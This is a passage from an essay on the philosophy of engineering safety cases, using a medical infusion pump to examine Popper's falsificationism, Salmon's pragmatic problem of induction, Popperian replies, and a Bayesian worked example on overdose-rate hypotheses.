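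The last of these differences is that safety cases have fewer motivated critics. Scientists have a stake in their theories, just as a company has a stake in selling its pump. But Lakatos thought that science normally consists of competing programmes, and rival scientists can build careers by finding each other's mistakes. A pump usually has only one safety case, written by the company that wants to sell it, and nobody profits from publishing a competing one.

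Institutions can supply some of these critics. Bishop says the UK's nuclear regulator requires checks by people independent of the supplier, which could in principle refute the claim that a system is acceptable. Rae's experience suggests why such checks are useful. He had seen many quantitative risk analyses of finished or nearly finished designs. Whenever one showed that a design was not safe enough and led to a correction, it did so when somebody reviewed the analysis, never while the analysts were carrying it out.

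### Relying on a claim that has passed its tests

Bishop's remark about confidence sounds like Popper, but Popper rejected the inference a hospital most needs, from cases it has observed to cases it has not. He agreed with David Hume that observations give us no information about unobserved cases. However many white swans we have seen, we cannot conclude that the next swan will be white, or even that it probably will be. This is the problem of induction. Popper thought science could do without induction, because scientists can propose theories, try to refute them and keep the ones that survive.

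Popper called a theory corroborated if it had stood up to severe tests. He insisted that a theory's degree of corroboration is only a report on its past performance, which "could not be used to predict future performance". But a hospital that connects a pump to a patient relies on how the pump will perform in future. Philosophers call the question of what could justify such reliance the pragmatic problem of induction.

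Salmon illustrates the difference between testing a prediction and relying on it with a story about a child's helium balloon on an aeroplane. A physicist correctly predicted that the balloon would move forwards when the plane accelerated, and a flight attendant bet him a miniature bottle of Scotch that he was wrong. The prediction was worth making as a test of the theory that everything loose moves backwards, whatever the balloon did, but it was worth betting on only if it was likely to come true. A hospital, like someone placing a bet, needs predictions that are likely to come true.

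Salmon's objection to Popper goes roughly like this, with the pump as an illustration:

1. Records of past tests do not by themselves imply anything about the future.
2. To get a prediction, we have to add a general statement, such as "the valve always closes when the motor stops".
3. The tests rule out some general statements but leave countless others that make conflicting predictions. "The valve always closes until midnight tonight, and never afterwards" fits every trial so far.
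4. Popper tells us to prefer the statement that is best corroborated.
5. If corroboration is only a report on the past, it gives us no reason to expect the preferred statement to predict better than the others.

Popper must therefore either treat corroboration as a guide to the future, which relies on the induction he rejects, or leave the hospital with no rational basis for trusting a tested pump.

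### The Popperian replies

John Watkins, a follower of Popper, replied in 1968 that someone who has to act should choose the better corroborated hypothesis because they have "nothing else to go on". Salmon points out that they could also toss a coin or choose the hypothesis with fewer letters. If Watkins meant that they have no other *rational* basis, he was assuming that corroboration is a rational basis for choosing, which is the point at issue.

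Popper endorsed Watkins's reply and added his own. He said that we should not rely on any theory, since nobody can show that one is reliable, but that we should prefer the best-tested theory when we act. He knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. Salmon answers that this would not persuade a follower of Hume, who thinks all methods of prediction are equally unjustified and could therefore also say that nothing is more rational than believing fortune cookies.

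Popper then suggested that we criticise the proposed action instead of choosing a theory. He argued that a plan that ignores the best-tested theories will fail under criticism, and that it is rational to adopt one that survives. This is a fair description of a safety review. But Salmon asked why the critics should use the best-tested theories. Popper replied that we should adopt critical methods that have themselves withstood severe criticism, but this too is a report on past performance.

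Salmon also separates predictive content from predictive import. A no-smoking sign has no predictive content, but it may still affect whether anyone smokes in the room. Similarly, the rule "use the best corroborated theory" makes no prediction, but it determines which predictions people act on. Popper needed to justify the rule, and he could not do so by pointing out that corroboration reports are only about the past.

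Watkins tried again in the 1980s, arguing that corroboration has been the most successful strategy over all human history. *Watkins and the pragmatic problem of induction* (1989) objects that nobody has to act in the past, and that extending the argument to the future presupposes induction. Watkins believed in 1983 that he had solved the problem, but he titled a 1995 article *How I Almost Solved the Problem of Induction*.

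Frederick accepts that Popper's advice to act on the best-tested theory is a form of induction, and wants Popperians to drop the advice. He thinks we can rationally act either on the best-tested theory or against it. Galileo, for example, built a telescope although the best optical theory of the time ruled it out. Frederick's position is consistent, and it suits inventors and scientists, who learn by trying things that theories forbid. It is little help to a regulator, because on this view approving a pump despite unfavorable test results would be as rational as rejecting it.

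David Miller, another defender of Popper, argues in *Putting Science to Work* (2007) that the influence of science on technology is almost entirely negative. On one reading, a theory helps engineers by ruling out designs that would fail. Much of safety engineering works this way. But a regulator who could only eliminate pumps would have no reason to prefer one that had passed 500 trials to an untested one, since neither would have failed a test. In *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism* (2014), Miller concedes that Popper's philosophy does not yet have as clear an account of some questions as it has of induction.

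Schramm argues in *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist ‘Induction’*, much as Salmon does, that Popper's approach either offers no solution to the problem of induction, as in Miller's version, or turns into a kind of induction, as in Alan Musgrave's.

Lakatos asked Popper to accept a "whiff of 'inductivism'", a principle that well-corroborated theories are more likely to be close to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Lakatos needed the same principle to connect progress with truth. A regulator who uses his standard to judge future designs also needs induction. The engineers in the progressive history of the pump made several predictions that came true, but this is a reason to trust their next valve only if successful predictions are a sign of future success.

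Staples reaches a similar conclusion about engineering. Popper's philosophy describes how engineers find and remove errors, but it does not explain how passing severe tests could justify an assurance. He thinks Mayo's theory may be more promising, but he is unsure whether it can deal with uncertainty from ignorance about a system as well as uncertainty from chance.

### Eliminating rivals by degrees

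A supporter of eliminative induction can run the same tests as Popper, but concludes that a hypothesis is probably true once the tests have eliminated every serious rival. Bloomfield and colleagues note that Bayesian epistemology, which represents degrees of belief as probabilities, can connect this method with modern science's emphasis on falsifiability. In the Bayesian version, evidence usually makes a rival less probable rather than contradicting it outright, and the rival is eliminated for practical purposes once it is improbable enough.

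Suppose engineers consider four hypotheses about the pump's overdose rate, and the pump then runs for 100,000 hours without an overdose. They multiply the starting probability of each hypothesis (invented here) by the chance of seeing no overdoses in that time if the hypothesis is true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

| Overdoses per 100,000 hours | Starting probability | Chance of a clean record | New probability |
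|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 97% |
| 5 | 29% | 0.7% | 1% |
| 20 | 20% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 so far, but 20 from now on because the valves wear out | 1% | 37% | 2% |

The clean record is logically consistent with all four hypotheses, so it strictly refutes none of them, but it makes the second and third very unlikely. At the start, the chance of an overdose in the first 10,000 hours was about 34%. The chance of one in the next 10,000 hours is now about 11%. A hospital needs predictions like this, but Popper would not allow corroboration to support them.

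de Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume’s Problem*, reports that many Bayesians came to regard this way of updating beliefs as a solution to the problem of induction. The last row of the table is a reason for doubt. The first and last hypotheses predicted the same record, so the record could not favour either. The first was 50 times as probable as the last at the start and still is. Anyone who had begun by thinking them equally probable would think so now, and would expect many more overdoses. The calculation tells people how to revise their beliefs consistently, but the confidence that the pump will go on working as it has so far was already in the starting probabilities.

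A regulator can therefore ask what supports those probabilities. Engineers can't investigate the idea that a valve will stop working at midnight for no reason, but they can test whether valves wear out, because that depends on the materials. They could artificially age some valves and see whether the valves stick. If a durable design would pass this test 95% of the time and one that wears out only 5% of the time, a pass would reduce the probability that the valves wear out from 2% to about 0.1%.

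Hume would object that this test also relies on the past, since the engineers assume that artificial ageing will go on resembling real ageing. They cannot answer this objection in general, but they can collect old valves from hospitals and check whether these have worn the same way as the artificially aged ones.
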